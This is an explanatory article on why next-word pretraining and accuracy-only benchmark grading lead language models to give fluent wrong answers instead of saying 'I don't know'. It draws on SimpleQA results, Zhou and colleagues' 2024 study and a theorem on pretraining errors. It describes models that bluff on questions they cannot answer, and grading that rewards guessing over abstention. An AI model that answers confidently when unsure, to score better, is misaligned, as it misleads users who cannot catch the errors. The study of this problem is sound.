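# Why training and grading push language models from "I don't know" toward plausible wrong answers

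## Abstentions, plausible errors and how they are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now use them to look up facts. Sometimes the reply is specific, fluent and false. Researchers call this a hallucination, or more plainly a plausible error, meaning a wrong answer that reads like a right one and comes without any warning. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI reports that its staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. The chatbot also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

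"I don't know" would have been a better reply each time. An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer because it is unsure.

### How developers train and test a model

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model step by step so that it better predicts the next word in a huge body of text. OpenAI points out that this text has no "true" or "false" labels, so the model has only examples of fluent writing to learn from. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with something other than an answer.

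Post-training is everything the developer does to the base model afterwards. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with suitable replies, producing an instruction-tuned model that follows requests. Training on human preferences shifts the model toward the kind of reply that people rated above the alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many replies, and the training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, call models trained in such ways "shaped up".

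A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers consult these scores when choosing data, architectures and algorithms. They also found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, whether it is "I don't know" or a wrong answer such as an invented birthday.

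### SimpleQA

When a question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain. Binary grading counts abstentions and errors together, so studying the difference requires a test that records them separately. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents one such test, SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI. The questions include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and on which U.S. television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted (KVOS-TV).

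Paid annotators wrote the questions in SimpleQA. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and a second annotator had to reach the same answer independently. The question writer also looked at replies from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one of them had got it wrong. SimpleQA is therefore hard by design, and a model's error rate on it does not estimate how often a chatbot makes errors in everyday use.

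A language model grades each reply by comparing it with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues illustrate the rules with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names both men and expresses uncertainty, because a reply that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even when hedged. "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as "not attempted", as does a suggestion that the user look it up online.

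OpenAI counts "not attempted" responses as abstentions when it reports results. Zhou and colleagues use a wider category, avoidance, which covers any reply that is not an answer, including abstentions, refusals on ethical grounds and off-topic text. The two categories differ little on SimpleQA but a lot for base models, because much of those models' avoidance is just text that fails to answer.

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, based on disagreements that arose when a third annotator answered a random 1,000 of them. One question, for instance, is faulty because reputable sources give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) criticize the test for wrong labels, lopsided topics and redundant questions, and offer a cleaned set of 1,000. SimpleQA also covers only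 short answers, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on it also writes reliable long replies.

### Four ways to count

A model answers a share *c* of questions correctly, answers a share *i* incorrectly and abstains on a share *a*, so *c* + *i* + *a* = 1. The four measures below use these shares.

Accuracy, *c*, is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, *i* is the share it answers wrongly, and *a* is the share on which it abstains. Accuracy among attempted questions is *c*/(*c* + *i*), which ignores abstentions. The share of non-correct replies that are wrong answers rather than abstentions is *i*/(*a* + *i*). Zhou and colleagues use this last measure, counting all avoidance in *a*, and call it ultracrepidarianism, an old word for the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge.

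Two OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, show how far the measures can diverge. Both are old by now and serve only as an illustration. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which lists GPT-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. OpenAI ran both models without web access.

| On SimpleQA | Formula | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | *a* | 1% | 52% |
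| Accuracy | *c* | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong share of all questions | *i* | 75% | 26% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | *c*/(*c* + *i*) | 24% | 46% |
| Wrong share of non-correct replies | *i*/(*a* + *i*) | 99% | 33% |

The older model, o4-mini, is 2 percentage points more accurate than its successor but makes almost three times as many errors. Over 4,326 questions, that is about 90 more right answers and about 2,100 more wrong ones. When o4-mini did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining almost every time, while its successor did so in one case out of three.

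The 2-point gap does not seem to be a fluke, although it is small for a test with 3% faulty items. Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for their *Nature* paper and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong for o4-mini, against 16.0% and 20.8% for the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini. The accuracy gap widened to 4.6 points and was statistically significant. Of the replies that were not correct, 97% of o4-mini's and 25% of GPT-5-mini's were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

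Another pair of models shows the same contrast. In the original SimpleQA results, GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% of the questions right and 90.5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, another small model of the time, got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong and did not attempt the rest. This comparison calls for some caution because the question writers selected for mistakes by OpenAI's models and not by Anthropic's. That selection makes a model's answers less accurate, but it hardly explains why GPT-4o-mini attempted 99% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku attempted a quarter of them.

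Sources define "hallucination rate" differently. In the GPT-5 System Card, it means the share of all questions answered wrongly. In *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual recall, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use it for the share of wrong answers among all replies that are not correct, including abstentions. Under the first definition, the rate is 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. Under the second, it is 33% and 99%.

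Each measure can also mislead. A model that abstains on every question makes no errors but is useless. A model that answers a single easy question and skips the rest has 100% accuracy among attempted questions. The wrong share of non-correct replies can instead make a good model look bad. A model that gets 95% of questions right and the other 5% wrong, never abstaining, scores 100% on this measure, the worst possible result. The measure covers only what a model does when it lacks the answer, so readers also need its accuracy to see how often that happens.

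Current models still rank differently depending on the measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark, the most accurate model in December 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of questions right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of non-correct replies that are wrong, with partial answers included in the denominator. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is close behind the leaders at 8%. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori. Asked a question in Māori, it can simply say that it doesn't know, whereas a model that knows a little Māori has to determine how confident to be in its answer.

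### Calibration

How far to trust an answer depends on the model's calibration, the agreement between how confident it is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician A. P. Dawid, explain calibration with the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the other percentages hold up in the same way. This takes less skill than it seems to. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

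Wei and colleagues measured the calibration of language models in two ways. First, they asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Answers with higher percentages were more accurate, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Second, they asked a model each question 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as a measure of confidence. By this measure, o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, was roughly calibrated, meaning that how often it gave an answer roughly matched how likely that answer was to be correct.

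So even models from 2024 provided usable information about which of their answers were doubtful, and selective abstention depends on such information. But a model can have this information and still not abstain. Kalai and colleagues give an extreme case, a model that answers every question wrongly but is perfectly calibrated because it attaches 0% confidence to each answer.

### What a wrong answer costs

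OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, because the harm an error does depends on the setting. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up load limit for an elevator could do a lot. The order itself is easy to defend, because a user who gets no answer knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, while one who gets a plausible error has no reason to look.

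There is little evidence that people reliably catch these errors, which makes the errors matter more. Zhou and colleagues asked participants, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' outputs were correct. In nearly every area tested, they accepted wrong answers as correct too often for safe use. The exceptions were easy additions and a range of anagrams, where checking is simple. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model's confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but where the model was wrong, the change was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The suggestions did not mislead people on balance, but they gave little help in spotting the model's mistakes.

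Confident wording adds to the problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants relied on answers phrased with certainty about 65% of the time. When such reliance rates are combined with how often each model was confidently wrong, the estimated chance that a person relies on a false answer is nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

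In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. A public database now lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material, most of them concerning people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. If the chatbot had replied that it knew of no such case, the user would have had to spend some more time on research. Checking every reply helps, but it can take up the hours that the tool was supposed to save, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026).

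Abstentions also have drawbacks. Some replace answers that would have been right, which is called over-abstention, and they can change how people treat the answers they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Withholding advice made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, and tended to make self-described novices less willing. The experimenters withheld advice at random, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to an adviser that abstains when it is likely to be wrong.

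Even so, 2,100 extra errors outweigh 90 extra right answers in almost any use where mistakes have consequences. But a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first. What in training and grading pushes a model that lacks the right answer toward a plausible error instead of "I don't know", and what would push it back?

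## The 2024 finding that larger, instruction-tuned models avoid less and err more

Zhou and colleagues published some of the first large-scale evidence of this push in *Nature* in September 2024. They compared 32 language models from 2020 to 2023, when developers turned programs that continue a text into chatbots that answer requests. Over that period, the models answered more questions correctly and followed instructions better, but they also gave more wrong answers because they almost stopped leaving questions unanswered.

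### How the comparison worked

Ten of the 32 models belong to OpenAI's GPT family, ten to Meta's LLaMA family, and twelve to the BLOOM family from BigScience, an open scientific project. The smallest, GPT-3 ada, has 350 million parameters, the numbers set during training. The largest with a known size has 176 billion. Seventeen are base models, and the other fifteen had some form of post-training.

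The post-training varied a lot. BigScience trained its BLOOMz models on a broad mix of tasks written as instructions. Meta trained LLaMA-2-chat on human preferences and added safety training. OpenAI began in 2021 by training models to imitate good replies, later used human preferences, and added moderation from GPT-3.5-turbo onward.

Each model worked through five sets of tasks:

| Task set | Questions | What makes a question harder | Example (difficulty) |
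|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | More digits to carry | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | More letters | "ngiotuq", for "quoting" (50) |
| City geography | 2,341 | A less well-known city | The most populous city less than 27 km from Toronto (92) |
| Science | 1,544 | People's own difficulty ratings | What shining a light through a diamond can do (37) |
| Text transformations | 730 | Longer texts and more changes | Extracting the domain from an email address (39) |

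The difficulty ratings run from 0 to 100. Zhou and colleagues surveyed people recruited online about how hard they expected questions to be. They then found a measurable property that tracked those expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and used it to rate every question. A rating of 50 means that people would expect the average person to fail half the time. Most participants were not experts, and small differences between ratings mean little.

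The scale matters because predictable errors do less damage. If a model failed only on questions people expect it to get wrong, users would know when to double-check its answers.

Zhou and colleagues asked each question in 15 phrasings, taken from or modeled on textbooks, exams, scientific literature and the internet. One addition prompt is an instruction ("Make the addition of 24427 and 7120"). Another is an unfinished sentence ("The sum of X and Y is"), which a base model only has to continue. The models gave about 4.2 million replies, too many to grade by hand, so the researchers wrote pattern-matching rules that sorted them into correct, wrong and avoidant.

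### More right answers and more wrong ones

Accuracy rose with size and post-training, as expected. But the post-trained models gave markedly more wrong answers than the base models, because avoidance fell by more than accuracy rose.

An invented example shows how right and wrong answers can increase together. Suppose a base model gets 20% of questions right and 30% wrong, and avoids the other 50%. Its developer then trains it to answer everything, and it answers half of the previously avoided questions correctly. The model now gets 45% right and 55% wrong. Its overall accuracy has more than doubled, and its accuracy on the questions it attempts has risen from 40% to 45%. But its user now gets 55 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 30, and wrong answers make up 100% of its non-correct replies, up from 38%.

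The change was sharpest in OpenAI's models. Avoidant answers dropped steeply between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, a 2022 model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and wrong answers increasingly took their place. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo, then nearly disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models showed a similar but smaller shift. "They are answering almost everything these days," José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, said in SiliconANGLE's *Study* (2024).

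The models' accuracy fell as questions got harder, but their avoidance generally did not rise to match, whereas a person who knows their limits would skip more of the harder questions. Zhou and colleagues found a few exceptions, including the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science, but even there the link between difficulty and avoidance was weak. In some other cases, avoidance rose at first and then leveled off while the questions kept getting harder. The extra failures on hard questions were therefore mainly wrong answers.

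Even on the easiest questions, none of the LLaMA models got 60% right, after a correction for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mostly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy tasks. The only nearly error-free results were GPT-4's on easy science questions. According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted in 2022 that the mismatch between what people find hard and what models find hard might diminish over time, but it had not done so in models up to GPT-4.

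Post-training did make the models more likely to give the same kind of reply however a question was phrased, though Zhou and colleagues still found pockets of variation at every level of difficulty. Some phrasings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones, so a user who settles on a wording because it worked on a hard question may get more errors with it on an easy one.

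### Separating size from tuning

Newer models tend to be larger and to have had more post-training, so comparing them by date can't show which of the two reduced avoidance. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the base and post-trained versions of six BLOOM models and three LLaMA-2 models. The two versions of each model share the same pretraining, so a difference between them should come from the post-training.

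The post-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. By the token counts that Zhou and colleagues list (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text), BLOOM's tuning added at most 2.4% to the text a model had already been trained on, and only about half a percent for the largest model. Pretraining had presumably given these models most of their knowledge, and the short extra training changed how they responded to questions.

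To isolate the effect of size, Zhou and colleagues plotted the replies against the computation that went into each model, separately for base and post-trained models. They left out OpenAI's later models because the company has not disclosed how much computation those used. With scale, wrong answers became considerably more common among base models and did not become rarer among post-trained ones.

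The shares of correct, avoidant and wrong answers add up to 100%, so if accuracy rises while the wrong share holds steady or increases, avoidance must fall. Larger models surely corrected many of the errors that smaller ones made, but they also answered questions that smaller models had avoided, and got enough of those wrong to offset the corrections. As a result, the proportion of non-correct replies that were wrong rather than avoidant rose sharply.

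Nine pairs is a small sample, and they show only the combined effect of post-training, not whether instructions, human preferences or safety training had the largest effect. The researchers also ran the largest BLOOMz model in a compressed form to fit it on their hardware, which may have reduced its correct answers and makes that pair slightly uneven. Still, the difference between base and post-trained models is large, and it appears in families that used quite different methods.

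Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers' aims explain much of the pattern. Developers wanted higher benchmark scores and models that looked diligent, and post-training usually penalized hedged replies.

### People let many of the errors through

People also did not reliably catch the additional errors. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to label each model's replies as correct, wrong or avoidant, or to say that they were unsure. According to Futurism, the participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers.

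The participants could tell when a question was hard, but they didn't reject more answers as a result. They were better at spotting wrong answers when the task made answers easy to check. Anyone can compare the letters of a proposed anagram solution with the letters in the puzzle, but judging a claim about the largest city near Akil takes local knowledge or a search.

The participants earned £9 an hour and had no personal stake in the answers. Someone about to act on a reply might check it more carefully, and an expert would spot errors that a layperson can't. But people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, which puts them in much the same position as the participants.

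### What the lost avoidance consisted of

Much of the base models' avoidance was text that did not address the question. Asked to add two numbers, a base model may write another exercise, as if continuing a worksheet, without having judged the sum too difficult. The data therefore do not support the idea that models used to admit ignorance, which is half of the obvious reading of these results. The other half is that training taught them to bluff.

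GPT-3 davinci and the base LLaMA models could solve some easy tasks only when the prompt was phrased suitably. This also suggests that part of their apparent caution was a failure to treat the text as a request, which instruction tuning is designed to fix.

Genuine abstentions made up a larger share of the avoidance that remained after post-training. Zhou and colleagues call this trend positive, but inconsistent and too weak to offset the overall decline in avoidance. Because total avoidance fell while the share of abstentions grew, post-trained models may have said "I don't know" either more or less often than base models did.

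Users did lose a warning sign, since nobody mistakes off-topic text for the answer to a sum. That loss matters whether or not the earlier models' avoidance counts as honesty, and it is the strongest part of the finding.

Some of the prompts also discouraged abstention. Published examples from the text transformation tasks instruct the model to generate nothing "apart from the requested output", which rules out replying that it can't do the task. A science prompt that requires the model to pick from the options provided rules out abstention too. Base models often ignored such instructions and post-trained models were built to follow them, so part of the measured difference may be due to instruction-following. This can't explain the whole difference, because prompts such as "Rearrange the letters 'ngiotuq' to make a single word" allow the answer "I don't know".

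Whether this makes the models "less reliable", as the *Nature* paper's title says, depends on the use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) uses the study to illustrate two separate questions: whether a given service can tolerate avoidance, and whether whoever checks the output can detect failures. It adds that an overall accuracy score answers neither. Someone brainstorming anagrams for a crossword may well prefer the model that always tries. A hospital that wants a patient's drugs listed alphabetically, one of the text transformation tasks, would rather have a visible failure than a list with one drug missing.

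Post-training does not have to remove abstention, since Claude 3 Haiku abstained on many SimpleQA questions. The study documents a tendency in three model families over a few years, and developers could evidently avoid it.

### Checks on later models

The study was already out of date when it was published. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected comments from outside researchers, several of whom raised this. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that the journal had received the manuscript in June 2023, more than a year before publication. OpenAI had since released GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it replies. Haya tried o1-preview on example prompts from the paper and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed.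 Zhou and colleagues also list the absence of reasoning techniques and external tools as a limitation.

Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia objected to the use of anagrams, long additions and distances between cities as tasks, because they are particularly hard for language models and few people use chatbots for them. Anagrams require rearranging single letters, which is difficult for a model that processes text in chunks of several letters. This objection weakens the study as an estimate of how often chatbots err in daily use. It has less bearing on avoidance, because a model ought to decline tasks it is bad at.

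Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues answered the complaint about the models' age by trying o1-mini, o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B on tasks from the same areas. o1-preview correctly unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". For the examples on avoidance, the researchers drew tasks at random from the hardest 1% in each area. On several of these, o1-mini and o1-preview worked for 50 to more than 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of saying that they couldn't solve the problem.

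Zhou and colleagues rightly call these examples anecdotal. The examples show that the old failures could still happen in models from 2024, but not how often. They also don't contradict Haya, since a model can be much better on average and still fail on "yummy". The examples of long, fruitless work are more telling, because the models answered even after extra reasoning had given them a chance to detect that they were stuck.

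More systematic tests have since found that the effect of size is less consistent. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests how models respond to questions about concepts that don't exist, where the right response is to say so or abstain. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, larger models were generally better at abstaining, up to 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion version did much worse, as did the 70-billion version of Meta's Llama 3, sometimes worse than the smallest models in the family. The 2024 trend therefore doesn't always hold, but developers can't rely on size alone to fix the problem either.

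Models are also still sensitive to wording, though to very different degrees. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that also requires a model to handle slight variations of an instruction. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% under the stricter score, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40%.

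### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark on the old question of whether models have a range of easy tasks on which they never fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 prompts, some with images, that most people can handle without special knowledge. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

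The prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and each model is tested repeatedly. A lenient score requires at least one success in four attempts, while a strict score requires consistent success across repeated tries and related versions. Of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five reached 100% on the lenient score, but they ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on the strict one. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

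Arithmetic explains part of that gap. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The strict score therefore shows how a small error rate affects someone who relies on a model repeatedly, more than it reveals a separate defect.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, overstates the problem in concluding that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. The one in thirteen refers to whole families of prompts, and the prompts are not typical easy questions because the benchmark, like SimpleQA, selects for mistakes. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a prompt that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong at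 least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd to an ordinary person.

With that allowance, the best current models look far more dependable on easy tasks than those of 2023. The earlier models scored less than 60% on the easiest questions, while the current ones score more than 96% on easy questions picked because models fail them. The two sets of tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is large. The main weakness is now visual perception, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. Additional reasoning helps much less there than with text and symbols. The 2024 tasks were all text, so they did not test visual perception.

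However, no model has reached the error-free range that Zhou and colleagues looked for, and the new benchmark can't test the other half of their finding because it credits only correct answers. A model that said it couldn't make out the neon sign would score no better than one that listed the wrong colors.

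## Why next-word pretraining produces plausible errors

A base model would make up facts even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this in the part of their *Nature* paper on pretraining. Their argument also explains why large base models rarely misspell a word or leave a parenthesis open, yet readily give a wrong birthday for an obscure person.

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns that birthdays lack. OpenAI illustrates the difference with pet photos. A program given millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog" can learn to tell the animals apart. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, even the most advanced program would keep making mistakes, because birthdays are essentially random.

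### Writing and judging

A base model can write text and can also assign a probability to existing text. It multiplies the probability of the first word by the probability of the second word given the first, and so on to the end. Kalai and colleagues use these probabilities to turn a question about writing into one about sorting valid statements from invalid ones, a problem researchers understand much better.

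The analysis starts with a set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish, and divides it into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in each. For example, if the texts each give a possible birthday for the same person in a fixed format, |*V*| is 1 and |*E*| is 364.

Next, they imagine a test of telling valid texts from errors. Half of the items come from the same source as the training text, which they assume has no errors. The other half are errors picked at random from *E*. To answer, they count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. This cut-off is the probability each error would have if the model wrote only errors, all equally often.

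This test is a thought experiment showing that if a model's probabilities separate valid texts from errors poorly, the model must also write errors.

### The theorem

For any error-free source of text and any language model, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own writing that consists of errors.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the cut-off misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
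- |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For one birthday it is 1/364.
- δ is the difference between the share of the model's writing that lies above the cut-off and the share of the source text that does.

To see why, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts an error. That error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, because errors fill half the test in equal shares. The classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice its share of the test. Wrongly accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

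Now suppose the valid texts that the classifier wrongly rejects make up 30% of the source text, and so 15% of the test. The model's writing falls below the cut-off about as often as the source text does, give or take δ, so about 30% of what it writes also lies there. Little of that can be valid, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because there are only |*V*| valid texts and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors, which again come to about twice the classifier's 15%.

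The bound can be very tight. Suppose the source text states one person's birthday, but the model's training sample happened to omit it. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 50%. δ is zero because the model gives no date a probability above the cut-off. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

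With unlimited error-free text, a model could match the source exactly and make no errors. It makes errors because it has to learn from a finite sample.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The theorem implies little about a model with a large δ, so the argument depends on pretraining to keep δ small. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to text *x*. The penalty −log *p̂*(*x*) is low when the model gives *x* a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

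A model that can't reliably predict a birthday therefore gets the lowest expected loss by spreading its probability over all the dates. Putting all the probability on "I don't know" would lead to a high loss, because the training text usually goes on to state a date.

Kalai and colleagues derive an exact link between δ and cross-entropy. Suppose a model places 60% of its probability on texts above the cut-off, but only 50% of the training text lies there. Scaling all of those probabilities down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would lower the cross-entropy. As this rescaling begins, the cross-entropy changes at a rate whose size is exactly δ. So if no small adjustment can improve the model, δ must be zero. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, at least approximately. Anyone with access to the training text and the model's probabilities can check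 whether δ is zero by comparing how often training samples and the model's own texts exceed the cut-off.

δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, since it compares only two overall shares. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero and knows nothing, much like the forecaster who announces "30%" every morning. A base model doesn't have to be well calibrated in any demanding sense for the theorem to apply.

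### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the remaining term, err_iiv, depends on how much the training text leaves out. Nobody can count this directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she saw only once, Turing's estimate of the chance that her next sighting will be a new species is 20/100, or 20%. Statisticians call the total probability of everything still unseen the "missing mass".

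Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, linked this estimate to hallucination. They considered arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They proved that the rate at which a model makes up such facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration. If half of all posts about people's lunches contained a fact found nowhere else, a calibrated model would make up about half of its lunch stories.

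That first version did not cover questions or abstentions. The *Nature* version covers both and uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. If ten training examples give Einstein's birthday eight times and two obscure people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, even though the share of people whose birthday appears once is 2/3.

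The step from missing facts to errors relies on the assumption that the right answers are random and independent of each other. A model can't have learned anything about a birthday absent from its training data, so it makes no difference to imagine drawing that date by lot after training has ended. On such questions the classifier does no better on average than a coin toss. Its misclassification rate is then at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of 2 in the theorem cancels the half. With a probability of at least 99%,

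err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The numerator is 2 because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and an abstention. The term with *N* allows for chance variation in the sample.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to this minimum. It memorizes every answer in the training data and guesses at random on the rest, which gives an upper limit for the best achievable error rate. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates, the formulas give:

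| Training examples | Subtracted for number of dates | Subtracted for sample size | Least possible error rate, before δ | Upper limit for the memorizing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 32.9 points | No bound | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The common summary that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% errors is a good approximation only for large amounts of data. At one million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 8%. The gap probably reflects the method of proof more than the behavior of models. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound, for their simpler setting, subtracts only 7/√*N* for a sample of *N* examples, or 0.7 percentage points at one million.

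Country capitals are facts too, but they appear repeatedly in the training text. Their singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound requires no errors, and models rarely get them wrong. The same is true of celebrities' birthdays, but other people's dates of birth and death may appear only in a single obituary.

Even a training set drawn from much of the web contains many facts only once. Kalai and Vempala explain that the web includes many unremarkable posts, such as the minutes of public meetings, and that developers try to remove duplicates from their data. They add that in many collections, such as words in a body of text, a constant share of the items appears exactly once even as the collection grows. Additional text repeats some old facts but also introduces new ones.

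### Errors from a poor model

Language models also make errors about facts that appear often in their training data. Authors publicize their articles and books, so most titles appear repeatedly on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, yet language models are notorious for making up references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

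Counting letters is a clearer case. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, OpenAI reports that the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The task is simple and needs no rare knowledge, but the model processes the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons before it replies, spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly.

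The theorem also covers these cases, because a model that represents a problem badly also classifies badly. Kalai and colleagues use the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the previous two. Suppose such a model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The previous two words are "out of" in both sentences, so no trigram model can classify more than half of the completions correctly. For multiple-choice questions with *C* options and no abstention, the minimum error rate is 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest misclassification rate possible for this kind of model. With two options and a misclassification rate of at least 1/2, the minimum is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 50%. More training text would not help, but a model that used earlier words as well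 would get both sentences right.

### Testing the link in small models

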